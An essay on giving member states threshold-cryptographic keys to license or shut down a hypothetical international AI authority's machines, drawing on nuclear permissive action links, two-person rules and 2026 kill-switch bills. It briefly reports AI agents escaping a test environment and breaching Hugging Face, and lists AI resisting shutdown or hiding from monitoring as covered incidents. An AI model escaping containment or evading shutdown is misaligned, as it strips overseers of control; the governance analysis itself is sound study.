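# Joint Key Control over an International AI Authority: Threshold Cryptography, Nuclear Locks and Member-State Vetoes

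## What it means for states to hold keys to an AI authority

Under joint key control, several parties each hold part of the means of operating a system, and a set number of them must act together to operate it. Armed forces have used forms of it for nuclear weapons, and cryptographers have devised similar schemes using secret numbers. Some writers on AI governance would apply it to an international authority that enforced limits on advanced AI. The authority's member states would hold the keys, and enough of them together could switch off the authority's own machines.

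No international AI authority exists, and the proposal for joint key control addresses a worry about how one could be misused. To stop any company or country from building dangerous AI, the authority would need computers, capable AI models and some control over the supply of chips. Those assets would themselves be dangerous if an ambitious director controlled them, or if one member state had quietly taken over the staff.

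### The nine-state case

Suppose that nine states, A to I, sign a treaty and set up an authority that runs data centers in several of their territories. Its AI models search chip records and network data for forbidden training runs. The authority also issues licenses, which are signed permissions with an expiry date. An advanced AI chip in any of the nine states works only while it has a license, so the authority can restrict its use. The data centers, models, software and chips through which the authority acts make up its enforcement system. Each state holds a key to that system. This invented example helps show what each party can do to the others, but it is not evidence of how real states would behave.

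Suppose the treaty allows any six members to dissolve the authority. After some years, several governments believe that the director is delaying licenses for firms in countries that criticize him. Six states vote to dissolve the authority. The director replies that two of the votes broke the treaty's notice rules, asks for arbitration, and keeps the machines running in the meantime.

The six states can apply the usual pressure by stopping payments, recalling their nationals from the staff and withdrawing the use of buildings. That would probably be enough against most international organizations, which can do very little without their members' money and people. It would be less effective against this authority, whose software does much of the work that staff would do elsewhere, so it can run for a while on reserves and a small staff. The six states' own companies and ministries also depend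 on chips that the authority licenses, and a government that stops paying may lose the use of its chips before the authority has to shut down. State C could send police to cut the power at the data center on its soil, but the sites in other countries would keep running.

The six states have a legal right to dissolve the body, but they can exercise it only by instructing the people they want to remove. Courts and treaties can penalize those people for disobeying, but cannot make disobedience impossible.

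A technical power would take the director out of that chain. The machines themselves would check for the states' joint signature and stop, or fail to restart, depending on the result. The director could still think the vote invalid, but his opinion would no longer affect the outcome. Knowing this beforehand, he would have less reason to defy a vote that would take effect anyway, and this deterrent might matter more than the shutdown itself.

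However, the technical power only removes the need for one party's cooperation. It does not make the six states' decision wise, and it works only as long as the machines check the signature, which depends on whoever builds and updates them.

### Keys, shares and thresholds

A digital key is a long secret number. The holder can use it to compute a digital signature, which is another number, for a message such as "the chips at site 3 may run until March 31". Anyone with the matching public number can check that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. Without the secret key, nobody can forge a valid signature in any practical amount of time. A chip can therefore verify an order regardless of who delivers it.

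A share is one piece of a key that several parties hold jointly. In the nine-state case there is a single joint key, and each government keeps a share of it in its vault. Saying that a state "holds a key" is shorthand for holding a share.

Under an m-of-n threshold, any m of the n holders can produce the joint signature, and fewer than m cannot. If the nine states use a six-of-nine threshold, any six can sign, so no particular state is indispensable. Five states cannot sign, even if they include the richest and best armed.

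A blocking group is a set of holders large enough to keep the others below the threshold. With n holders and a threshold of m, it needs at least n − m + 1 members, which here is 9 − 6 + 1 = 4. If four states refuse, only five remain to sign. Raising the threshold by one reduces the number of states needed to block by one, from all nine at one-of-nine to a single state at nine-of-nine.

### Authorizing, vetoing and disabling

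A proposal to "give states a veto" over an AI authority could mean letting them authorize acts that would otherwise be impossible, block a proposed act while everything else continues, or shut down the whole system, including operations that never needed approval. The same nine key shares could serve any of these purposes, and what a group of states can do with them depends on which actions the machines require a signature for.

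| Six signatures are needed to... | Any six states can... | Any four states can... | Fewest states able to stop the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve one act, such as cutting off a company's chips | let the cut-off go ahead | prevent that cut-off, while all other work continues | no number can |
| order a stop | stop the machines | prevent the stop, so the machines run on | six |
| renew permission to run | keep the machines running for another period | withhold renewal, so the machines stop when the license lapses | four |

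If a stop order needs signatures from six of the nine states, four states that always side with the director can block it by refusing to sign. If renewing the permission to run takes six signatures, those four cannot keep his machines running unless two more states sign. Four states hostile to him could not order a stop under the first rule, but under the second they could let the permission lapse by refusing to sign.

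If a state has lost its key share or its government has collapsed, its silence counts in practice as a refusal. That helps keep the machines running when states must approve a stop order, and helps stop them when states must approve renewed operation.

Renewal is less familiar, but people have already suggested it for AI hardware. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) reports that Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described a keep-alive signal built into each data-center chip. The chip would operate only if it received a message from the authorities every minute. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that need a valid operating license. Neither account describes dividing the signal or license among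 several governments.

A treaty could easily include only the power in the first row of the table. The nine states would then have to approve every chip cut-off and could refuse any request from the director, but they would have no way to stop a model that acted without a request. They might still think they had the authority under control.

### The argument over national kill switches

By late November 2026, international control of AI had not gone beyond calls and proposals. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) noted that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has called for a US-led global regulatory body. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI,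 calls for switches for companies and for governments, and suggests there could also be infrastructure for an international one.

The political debate at the time was about switches within individual countries. It intensified after July, when autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23. The bill would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would apply to systems whose training took more than $100 million of computing at market prices, and to operators that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the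 previous year.

The emergency power belongs to one official, the Secretary of Homeland Security, who may order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The term covers interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from monitoring, a loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills ten or more people or does at least $100 million of damage. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force while it waits, and the request fails if the Secretary has not answered after five days. A federal appeals court can review the order afterwards.

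Under this bill the company still controls the shutdown. The Secretary orders it to shut the system down, and the bill backs the order with an audit and fines of up to $20 million a day for defiance. The maximum fine is about fifteen times the daily revenue that the smallest company covered by the bill earns from the system. On November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the Congress. The same article raised a question about the bill's scope, because the bill exempts incidents that happen in structured testing and the Hugging Face breach began in a test.

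A broader bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a federal department that could order dangerous systems to be disconnected or disabled. It also calls for international agreements against superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). This bill, too, was in committee.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required companies to be able to turn off the AI models they directly control. He cited the risk to innovation and worried that smaller models, which the bill exempted, could also be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* (2026). On September 18, 2026 he signed an executive order that did not impose a kill switch but gave officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend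 changes to state law, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reported. One idea under study was a switch whose effectiveness an independent organization would keep verifying, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). This bears on joint control because it would separate the party that holds the switch from the party that checks whether it works.

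The British proposals came closer to physical control. In May a group of MPs led by Alex Sobel backed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let a minister shut down data centers or AI systems posing a catastrophic risk. Data-center operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and rehearse its use, but could have challenged an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar amendment in September. The government refused on September 11. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026), a government spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop others from developing or misusing them abroad.

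Ministers then sought powers to inspect AI companies rather than to stop them. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October they proposed a clause giving the government wide discretion to inspect these companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

The US government has already stopped advanced models for nearly everyone without a new switch. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at that scale, so the order amounted to a global shutdown. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that Washington has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent rules for using it. For other countries, the episode gave some support to the complaint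 in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) that a domestic switch is half a remedy while British firms rely on foreign technology.

### How joint control by states differs

The national proposals defend against an AI system or its developer by letting one government decide whether to use the switch, while companies keep the machinery. The nine states would share that decision, and their switch would target the authority's own machines, so it would chiefly be a defense against the authority.

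This changes how much the technology itself has to enforce. Lieu's bill can leave the switch with the company because the company is subject to a state with courts, inspectors and police. No comparable institutions can reliably enforce an order against an authority that controls its members' chips, so the nine states cannot count on it to obey and need the signature check.

Some objections to national switches are weaker here. The Indian Express (2026) listed common ones, including that AI runs in data centers worldwide with backups, and that hackers might seize the switch. The nine states need to turn off only a system whose sites and machines they helped to specify, not AI in general. Their task is closer to the easy case that Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation described to Hall, in which the defender knows where the servers are and can unplug a cable. Vermeer called doing the same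 on a global scale almost impossible. The licensed chips are a difficult exception because they sit in thousands of buildings, and the treaty would have to say whether they stop or run freely once the authority is gone.

Vermeer's other objection carries over more strongly. He said that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, the incentives don't favor using it, because a shutdown costs money and weakens competitive position. States would face a similar problem, since switching off the authority would also switch off their protection against each other's AI programs. A government might tolerate a good deal of misconduct by the authority before taking that risk.

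*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) criticizes lawmakers for leaving unclear who can trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. A six-of-nine rule settles the first question, but the nine governments would still have to agree on the other two, preferably before the first dispute with the director.

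## Two demands on a shared off-switch: always available, never misused

The nine states want an off-switch that works whenever they need to stop the authority and that nobody can use for any other purpose. Governments have long wanted something similar from their nuclear arsenals. Under the standard in the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it and never detonate otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the difficulty of meeting both demands the always/never problem. Later writers mostly call it a dilemma, because a precaution that helps meet one demand tends to make the other harder to meet.

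For example, a country that fears a surprise attack can keep its warheads assembled and ready to launch. Arceneaux explains in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* that this makes retaliation more reliable but leaves fewer barriers against an accident or a disobedient officer. If the country stores its warheads in pieces, no officer can launch one alone, but an enemy has more time to destroy them before the country can assemble them.

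In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, Narang (2019) describes command systems as a balance between positive and negative control. Positive control ensures that a weapon works when leaders want to use it. It depends on communications that survive an attack, or on crews who can launch without hearing from the capital. Negative control prevents anyone from using the weapon until leaders authorize it, for instance through coded locks or rules that require several people to act together.

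The right balance depends partly on how much harm a delay would do. Cold War planners worried that a Soviet strike might paralyze the command system before any order went out. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, argues that the United States could now reasonably wait many hours before answering a surprise attack, and can therefore put more weight on control and deliberation.

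Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilian leaders control nuclear weapons far more tightly than conventional ones. In the United States, this demand puts control in one person's hands, since a proper order is an order from the president. The nine states have no shared president. Under a six-of-nine rule, any six valid signatures make an order proper, and the machines that check them cannot detect whether the six governments want to stop a tyrant or help a friend.

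### Four errors

The dilemma applies to both the authority's enforcement system and the off-switch. The enforcement system must work against anyone who trains forbidden models, but must never help some states dominate the others. The off-switch must work against an authority that no longer obeys its members, but must never be used for blackmail or to protect a member that is breaking the rules.

| Error | How it might happen among the nine states | Who bears the cost |
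|---|---|---|
| Enforcement fails against a violator | State B trains a forbidden model and the authority cannot cut off its chips | Everyone the model endangers, and especially the states that kept to the limits and fell behind |
| Enforcement serves domination | The director and two member states cut off a rival's companies on a pretext | The rival's companies, its government and the people who depend on them |
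| The off-switch fails against a rogue authority | The states vote to stop the machines, and the machines keep running | Every member outside the director's circle |
| The off-switch serves blackmail or shields a violator | Four states stop the machines to win concessions, or because one of them is about to be caught | States that rely on the limits for their security, and users who need licensed chips |

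An off-switch that is easy to use protects members well against a domineering authority, but it also makes it easier for a violator's friends to end enforcement. When four states stop the machines to protect a violator, that is a failure of enforcement as well as a misuse of the switch. If the switch fails against a director who is bullying some of the members, the bullying continues.

The nuclear comparison is a little misleading here. If a nuclear weapon fails to launch when it should, its owner loses a deterrent, but the failure causes no explosion. But stopping the authority could start a dangerous race, because every member would have to wonder what the others were training.

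Blackmail is also harder to define than unauthorized launch. In *Part III* of a series on security processors built into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider letting each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI computing power. They don't expect the blocs to do this regularly, but the option would give states that are behind in AI some leverage to press the leaders to slow down or share technology. But when they discuss chips that lock unless governments keep approving their software, they worry that one government could use its veto to extract excessive concessions. The power is the same in both cases, and whether its use counts as blackmail or fair bargaining depends on what the government asks for.

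A particularly worrying case combines blackmail with cheating. Suppose State B secretly finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips, then refuses to sign the approvals that everyone else's chips need. The other states' chips lock while B's keep working. Letting any one state stop the system relies on the stoppage hurting that state too, but this one wouldn't hurt B.

### What happens when the keys are silent

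The default state is what the machines do when no valid signature reaches them. Narang makes a similar distinction for nuclear forces. If no word comes from the capital, the weapons stay unusable in forces that "fail safe", while in forces that "fail deadly" the people holding the weapons can still fire them. British missile submarines fail deadly because they carry everything needed for a launch on board.

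If no message arrives, the authority's machines stop if they need a fresh license to keep running, but continue if only a signed order can stop them. Stopping the machines protects the members from the director but exposes them to violators whom the authority would otherwise have restrained, so stopping is not necessarily the safe default that it is for a warhead.

The treaty would also need to specify what the companies' licensed chips do by default if the authority shuts down. If they stop when new licenses stop arriving, shutting down the authority would eventually shut down AI computing across the nine states, and any group able to stop the authority could threaten to do that. If they run freely, the threat is weaker, but anyone who wants to race to build more powerful AI would face fewer limits.

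Aarne and Petrie describe a middle course, which they call a baseline ruleset. When a chip's permission expires, the chip falls back to a restricted mode that still allows ordinary small-scale work. They compare this ruleset to a bill of rights because no later rule could remove it. They also suggest treating chips used for AI research differently from chips that run existing services, so that a veto could halt research without halting hospitals or power grids.

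The nine states could use the same idea for the authority itself. If its license lapsed, its machines might keep renewing existing chip licenses but lose the ability to cut anyone off or to train new models. The members would then have less to fear from a lapse, and a blackmailer would have less to threaten them with. However, a director who renews everyone's licenses still has some power, and Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be very hard to build into the early versions of their chips.

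### From the number who can renew to the number who can stop

If renewing the authority's license requires signatures from m of n states, at least n − m + 1 states must withhold theirs to stop the machines. When that many don't sign, at most m − 1 signatures remain, so the license lapses. With one more signature, the others could still renew it. If six of nine states must sign, for example, four can stop the machines by not signing.

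The number needed to renew and the number needed to stop always add up to n + 1, which is ten here, so the states can't require a large group for both. With a five-of-nine threshold, both numbers are five.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) is one of the founding papers of threshold cryptography. Shamir pointed out that by choosing how many key shares to issue and how many are needed to act, a group can let any sufficiently large majority act and any sufficiently large minority block it. He also warned that if every member has a veto, the group may be unable to do anything.

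Under a k-of-n rule, a major state needs n − k + 1 votes to block a change alone. Aarne and Petrie write that it needs n − k, which is one too few. If a change needs six of nine votes, a state with three cannot block it, because the other six are enough to pass it. The state would need a fourth vote to leave the others with only five.

The formula also holds only if all nine states can sign. If war or an accident leaves three of them unable to, the other six must all agree to renew, and any one of them can stop the machines by refusing. Each absent state reduces by one the number of deliberate refusals needed to stop the machines. Under a six-of-nine stop order, the same three absences mean that all six remaining states must sign to stop the machines. After a fourth absence, the remaining states cannot order a stop.

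### When one state's license is enough

The opposite extreme from unanimous renewal is a rule that lets one signature keep a system running. Aarne and Petrie propose this to protect against abuse of chip licensing. A chip would accept a license from any one of a set of major states, so disabling it would require all of them to refuse. If all nine states were in the set, the threshold would be one of nine.

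This rule gives strong protection against domination, because a director and eight governments could not cut off a company that the ninth was willing to license. But it also means that a violator needs only one government willing to license it, and a licensing state that breaks the rules can license its own chips. Enforcement against those states is therefore close to impossible unless they consent.

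On the authority's own machines, the same rule would let the director keep operating as long as one government supported him. That might suit states that mainly fear blackmail, since no single state or small group could shut the authority down, but it would be a poor choice for states that mainly fear the director. Those states could accept a license from any one state for ordinary companies' chips and still require six signatures for the authority's machines, but they would give up a good deal of enforcement.

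Aarne and Petrie find a further problem with applying a one-signature rule to software. In the design they start from, every approving state must sign a new set of rules, and each set expires after a fixed time, such as three months. If the states can't agree on the next set, some fraction of them can extend the current one. If a single state could grant that extension, it might sign stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed.

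Requiring a majority for extensions makes this kind of cheating harder but brings back the threat of a shutdown. With three approving states, an extension needs two approvals, and blocking one also takes two states (3 − 2 + 1). Any two could therefore refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

### War, cyberattack and lost communications

A key holder may be silent because someone has cut a cable, destroyed a ministry or blocked a network, rather than because it refuses. Different people benefit from such an attack under each of the two defaults.

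If the machines run until they receive a stop order, a director who wants to keep them running can disconnect them from the channel that carries the order and blame the outage on a fault. He doesn't need to forge a signature or persuade any government. If the machines need a license to keep running, disconnecting them only ensures that they stop when it expires. This is probably the best argument for requiring a license, because the director has to obtain it from the states and cannot make it himself.

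Suppose a member government is about to be caught breaking the rules and wants to disable the authority. If the authority's machines need a license renewed by six of nine states, that government can refuse to sign and use a cyberattack to keep three others from signing until the license lapses. It doesn't need to steal any key shares. The same attack would fail against machines that keep running unless ordered to stop, because a stop order would need six signatures.

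War makes both defaults worse. Some governments may be unable to sign, and others may refuse because they are fighting each other, so a license could lapse just when states have the strongest reasons to build dangerous AI. But if the machines keep running when governments don't respond, the authority could go on operating with nobody left who can stop it, and whoever captured its data centers might gain control of a working enforcement system.

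The length of the license determines how long the authority can operate without a renewal from the states. With a three-month license, it could survive an outage of several weeks if the states had renewed shortly before, but a rogue director who had just obtained a renewal would also have three months left. The one-minute signal that Mark Nitzberg suggested for data-center chips would limit a rogue director to one minute, but a broken cable would also stop legitimate use within a minute.

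Nuclear commanders faced the same problem, and one of their answers was pre-delegation, or giving officers permission in advance. In 1957, President Eisenhower authorized the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances if there was no time to get a decision from him. Feaver and Geers point out that an officer can only act on such permission if he already has everything he needs to give a valid order. He could therefore give an unauthorized order, and nobody below him could tell the difference.

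The nine states could do something similar by signing licenses ahead of time and leaving them with a caretaker. The authority could then keep operating during a long outage, but whoever held the licenses could also keep it running against the states' wishes.

Permission given in a crisis can be hard to take back. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes how a US president who feared losing contact with his forces might release a code that unlocks all their long-range missiles. Replacing the codes afterwards often takes a full day at a missile base. Some submarines would first have to return to port, which can take days or weeks. An advance license would similarly remain valid until it expired. The states could add a way to cancel it, but the director could try to keep a cancellation, like any other stop order, from reaching the machines.

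Using short licenses in normal times and longer ones in an emergency has risks. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, describes the nuclear version, conditional control, in which leaders keep tight control in peacetime and, early in a crisis, hand over the ability to launch. Among its dangers, he lists weaker political oversight at a time when misperception is already more likely. The authority would face an additional problem if the director had a say in what counts as an emergency, since declaring one would give him more time before the states could stop him.

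## Locks and two-person rules in nuclear command

The United States relies on hardware and procedures for part of its negative control. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. A two-person rule prevents any crew member from carrying out a critical act alone. The nine states would want versions of both.

### Locks for weapons stationed with allies

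By the early 1960s the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe, including bombs for allied aircraft on alert. American law required the United States to keep control of these weapons, but in the field that control depended on American custodial officers. President Kennedy wondered whether the arrangement "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to lock them.

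Permissive action links (PALs) were a response to fears that an ally would seize a nuclear weapon or that a deranged individual would try to fire one. The computer scientist Bellovin (2004) writes that a PAL should also stop enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops, but that concern about allies was the original motivation.

In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons that the United States had sent or would send to NATO commands. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had estimated the cost of five programs. The smallest would have covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert, for about $3 million. Kennedy chose the largest, which also covered the weapons of American forces in Europe and would cost about $23 million. Wiesner expected it to take until August 1964.

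The Joint Chiefs of Staff were unenthusiastic about the lock. They argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier, and they thought the weapons in Europe were safe enough. To placate them, officials renamed the lock a "permissive action link", which sounded less like a restriction on officers. Accounts differ on whether it was first called a "prohibited", "proscribed" or "prescribed" action link.

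A PAL blocks a step that must happen before a weapon can arm, and the code only removes that block. Under Wiesner's plan, most of the aircraft bombs and longer-range missile warheads would get an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take one would get a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Later designs put parts of the lock deep inside the weapon. Some also encrypt information that the weapon needs to detonate properly, so the code recovers that information as well as removing the block.

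Wiesner pointed out that officials could use the same lock and keep its code at any level of command. If a distant headquarters held the code, a custodial officer could not arm the weapon until that headquarters sent it. If a commander gave the code to the custodial officer, the weapon would be as ready for use as it was without the lock, and no better controlled.

The first electromechanical locks took four-digit codes, which allow only ten thousand combinations. Over the following decades, later models took six digits, then twelve, and locked up after too many wrong entries. Some accepted a special code that disabled the weapon, and the most advanced ones disabled it automatically after repeated wrong entries. One early combination lock had a five-number code that two people could divide so that both knew the middle number and each knew two of the others.

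### What a lock can do after a seizure

Wiesner listed four things a PAL might achieve, in rising order of difficulty:

1. stop a single disturbed person;
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in combat;
4. make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it.

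He expected the available locks to deter troops from unauthorized use and probably to give decisive protection against a disturbed individual. But he wrote that the fourth aim "cannot be fully achieved" without further work on weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock.

A captor has time, tools and perhaps experts to defeat a lock, which a soldier acting on impulse does not. Narang accordingly describes PALs and similar devices as ways to delay people who already possess a weapon. The delay helps if the owner can use it to retake or destroy the weapon, as American forces might, but otherwise it only postpones the problem.

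Disabling the weapon is more reliable because it leaves the captor without a usable weapon. The owner loses the weapon too, but the United States can tolerate that loss because it has nearly four thousand others.

The delay from a lock can also be long enough for diplomacy. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory. It had physical control of the weapons but could not operate them, because they depended on electronic locks and a command system that Russia controlled. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to have the weapons destroyed, so it is not known how long the locks would have held against a government determined to defeat them.

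### How a Minuteman crew launches

The Minuteman is an American land-based intercontinental missile. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how a launch order would reach its crews. The president contacts a command center, probably the one at the Pentagon, and proves his identity with a code from a card that he or his military aide carries. Officers there turn his order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles. They could send it within a minute.

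Two officers receive the message in an underground launch control center. They then go through these steps:

1. They open a safe that has two locks. Each officer can open only one of them.
2. They take out a sealed authenticator, which contains another code, and compare it with the one in the message. Both must agree that they match.
3. They enter the number of the strike plan into the launch computer, which gives the missiles their targets, and unlock the missiles with the codes in the message.
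4. At the set time, both turn their launch keys together. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

Each two-officer crew casts only one vote. A squadron of 50 missiles has five crews, and two crews must vote to launch. Knight-Boyle points out that six of the ten officers could therefore refuse and the missiles would still launch.

Her example works only if the six officers who refuse all belong to the same three crews. If four officers refused, each in a different crew, only one crew could still vote, and the launch would fail. Even then, the military might still be able to launch the missiles, because it also has aircraft that can do so if the ground centers are out of action.

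Under Air Force policy, the two-person rule requires two people to be present, each of whom knows the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong or unauthorized. The rule provides little protection if the second officer turns a key whenever a colleague asks.

Missile submarines add a restriction on the whole crew. Some launch keys are kept in safes that nobody on board can open until the combination arrives with the launch order, so even a crew that unanimously wanted to launch would need the combination from outside.

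### All zeros, and the slow spread of locks

Locks reached the rest of the arsenal slowly. In March 1963, nine months after Kennedy's order, the US National Security Council was still trying to speed up the work in Europe with its *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). In August the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for those missiles until officials had studied a feasibility report.

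In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that various tactical weapons, shorter-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield, still had no PALs. Equipping them all took another two years. The Defense Department did not finish installing a coded control device on submarine missiles until 1997. Before then, submarine crews had the technical ability to launch after losing contact with national leaders.

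It is unclear how much the codes restrained anyone once the Minuteman force had them. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a critic of American nuclear procedures, said that the codes were all set to 00000000 because Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, worried that the real codes might not be available in a war. He said that until 1977, crews had to confirm the zeros as part of the launch checklist.

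The Air Force later told the House Armed Services Committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. It mentioned Blair by name and apparently meant to contradict him, but its answer doesn't settle what the locks were set to. Read literally, the answer is consistent with his account, because a lock can be set to zeros for years without anyone using it to enable a missile.

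If Blair was right, the people in charge of readiness left the lock in place but made it useless as a control. The nine states could do something similar without breaking any rule. A government that grew tired of renewing a license every few weeks might leave its key share with its representative at the authority's headquarters, where the director could pressure him.

### The person above the locks

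PALs and two-person rules prevent people from using nuclear weapons without an order, but they don't restrain the person who gives the order. As of 2025, only the president could order the use of US nuclear weapons, and he did not have to consult anyone. Knight-Boyle writes that the president could do so even if every adviser in the room objected.

In late 1973, Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training as a Minuteman missile officer when he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and eventually discharged him. At his hearing, it said that an officer carrying out an order had no need to know whether the order was lawful. Hering said he had always been willing to follow orders and had assumed there were checks on the president that someone could explain to him.

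Blair (2020) recalls in *Loose Cannons* that he was on duty in Montana in October 1973, with 50 missiles under his crew's control, when American forces went to their highest alert since the Cuban missile crisis. He wondered about President Nixon's state of mind, but didn't know that Nixon had gone to bed drunk and that a group of officials had ordered the alert while he slept. This was an alert and not a launch order, but Blair's crew had no way to find out who had made the decision.

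Knight-Boyle concludes that only senior officers at the command center, and probably the head of Strategic Command, would know enough to challenge an unlawful order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told her that he would ask the president why they were discussing nuclear weapons at all, and that officers must refuse an illegal order. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official, was not very worried about a president who suddenly went mad in peacetime, but he saw much less protection against one who behaved erratically during a war, when it is easier to argue that a strike is lawful.

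Officials have sometimes improvised a check on the president. In 1974 Schlesinger told military officers to bring any nuclear order from Nixon to him or to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. In the last days of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, similarly asked to be told of any such order. Neither man could have bound the officers below him. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, asks why anyone who relies on an informal veto doesn't want to make it formal. He thinks improvisation may be the worst option, because the outcome is unpredictable for all but the most obviously crazy orders.

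### One decider or several

Presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a restraint. Wellerstein traces it to August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when President Truman barred further atomic attacks without his explicit authority. For years afterwards, officials saw a civilian president as a check on a military that might be too ready to use the bomb. But Wellerstein notes that requiring two civilians to agree would also be a form of civilian control.

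The main argument for letting one person decide is speed. A president who learned of incoming missiles might have less than ten minutes to choose a response. A second argument is that if a launch needed several people's consent, an enemy might stop the United States from retaliating by killing one of them. Knight-Boyle raises the same objection to giving another official a veto, and adds that the usual candidate, the Secretary of Defense, is appointed by the president and so unlikely to restrain him.

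Wellerstein discusses a proposal by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter that tries to answer both arguments. The president would need the consent of the next two people in the line of succession, usually the vice president and the speaker of the House, but could act alone if he could not reach them in a reasonable time. That exception would reduce the danger from an enemy, but it would give a president who wanted to act alone a reason to make the other two hard to reach.

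These arguments are weaker against the nine states. Their disputes with the director would usually last weeks rather than minutes, although a dangerous AI model might move faster. They could also still act after losing one key holder, because only six of the nine are needed. The objection about appointees applies better, because a small state that depends on a larger one may be no more independent than a cabinet secretary.

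Wellerstein also looks abroad for alternatives, though secrecy makes the details uncertain:

| Country | Who must agree, as far as Wellerstein can tell | What is unclear or could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | two of three: the president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff | the president's agreement may always be necessary |
| France | the president and a senior officer on his staff, each with half the codes | the officer may or may not be able to start the process |
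| China | the heads of two civilian committees | in 2019 one man headed both |
| Israel | the prime minister and the defense minister | when one person holds both posts, another minister steps in |

China's arrangement formally has two votes, but one person could cast both. Wellerstein thinks no system that uses separate offices as a check should allow this. Israel apparently solves the problem by naming a substitute, and the nine states could do the same if two of them merged or formed a joint government.

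Wellerstein warns that small groups are more prone to groupthink, while in large ones people may stop feeling responsible and decision-making may become unworkable. He doesn't claim to know the right group size, and calls for more use of research on how real groups behave.

### What an AI authority could borrow

Separating the key holders is the easiest part to copy, since the nine states would keep their shares in different countries, while the Minuteman switches are several feet apart. The states could also copy the two layers of the voting system by requiring two officials in each state to release its share. This would protect a state against theft by a single insider, but it would also let either official veto the state's signature. Under a six-of-nine threshold, four officials in four different states could therefore block the license, while six officials in three states could not.

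The authority would also need authentication, as nuclear command does. Bellovin reports a claim that Kennedy's order on PALs led the National Security Agency to invent public-key cryptography. If that is true, the signatures that the authority's machines would check grew out of work on PALs.

However, a launch crew checks only whether an order is genuine, and the Air Force removed a man who wanted to ask more. The nine governments would hold keys so that they could ask more. They would need to know what the authority had been doing since the last renewal. If all their information came from the director, they would be about as poorly placed to judge as a launch crew.

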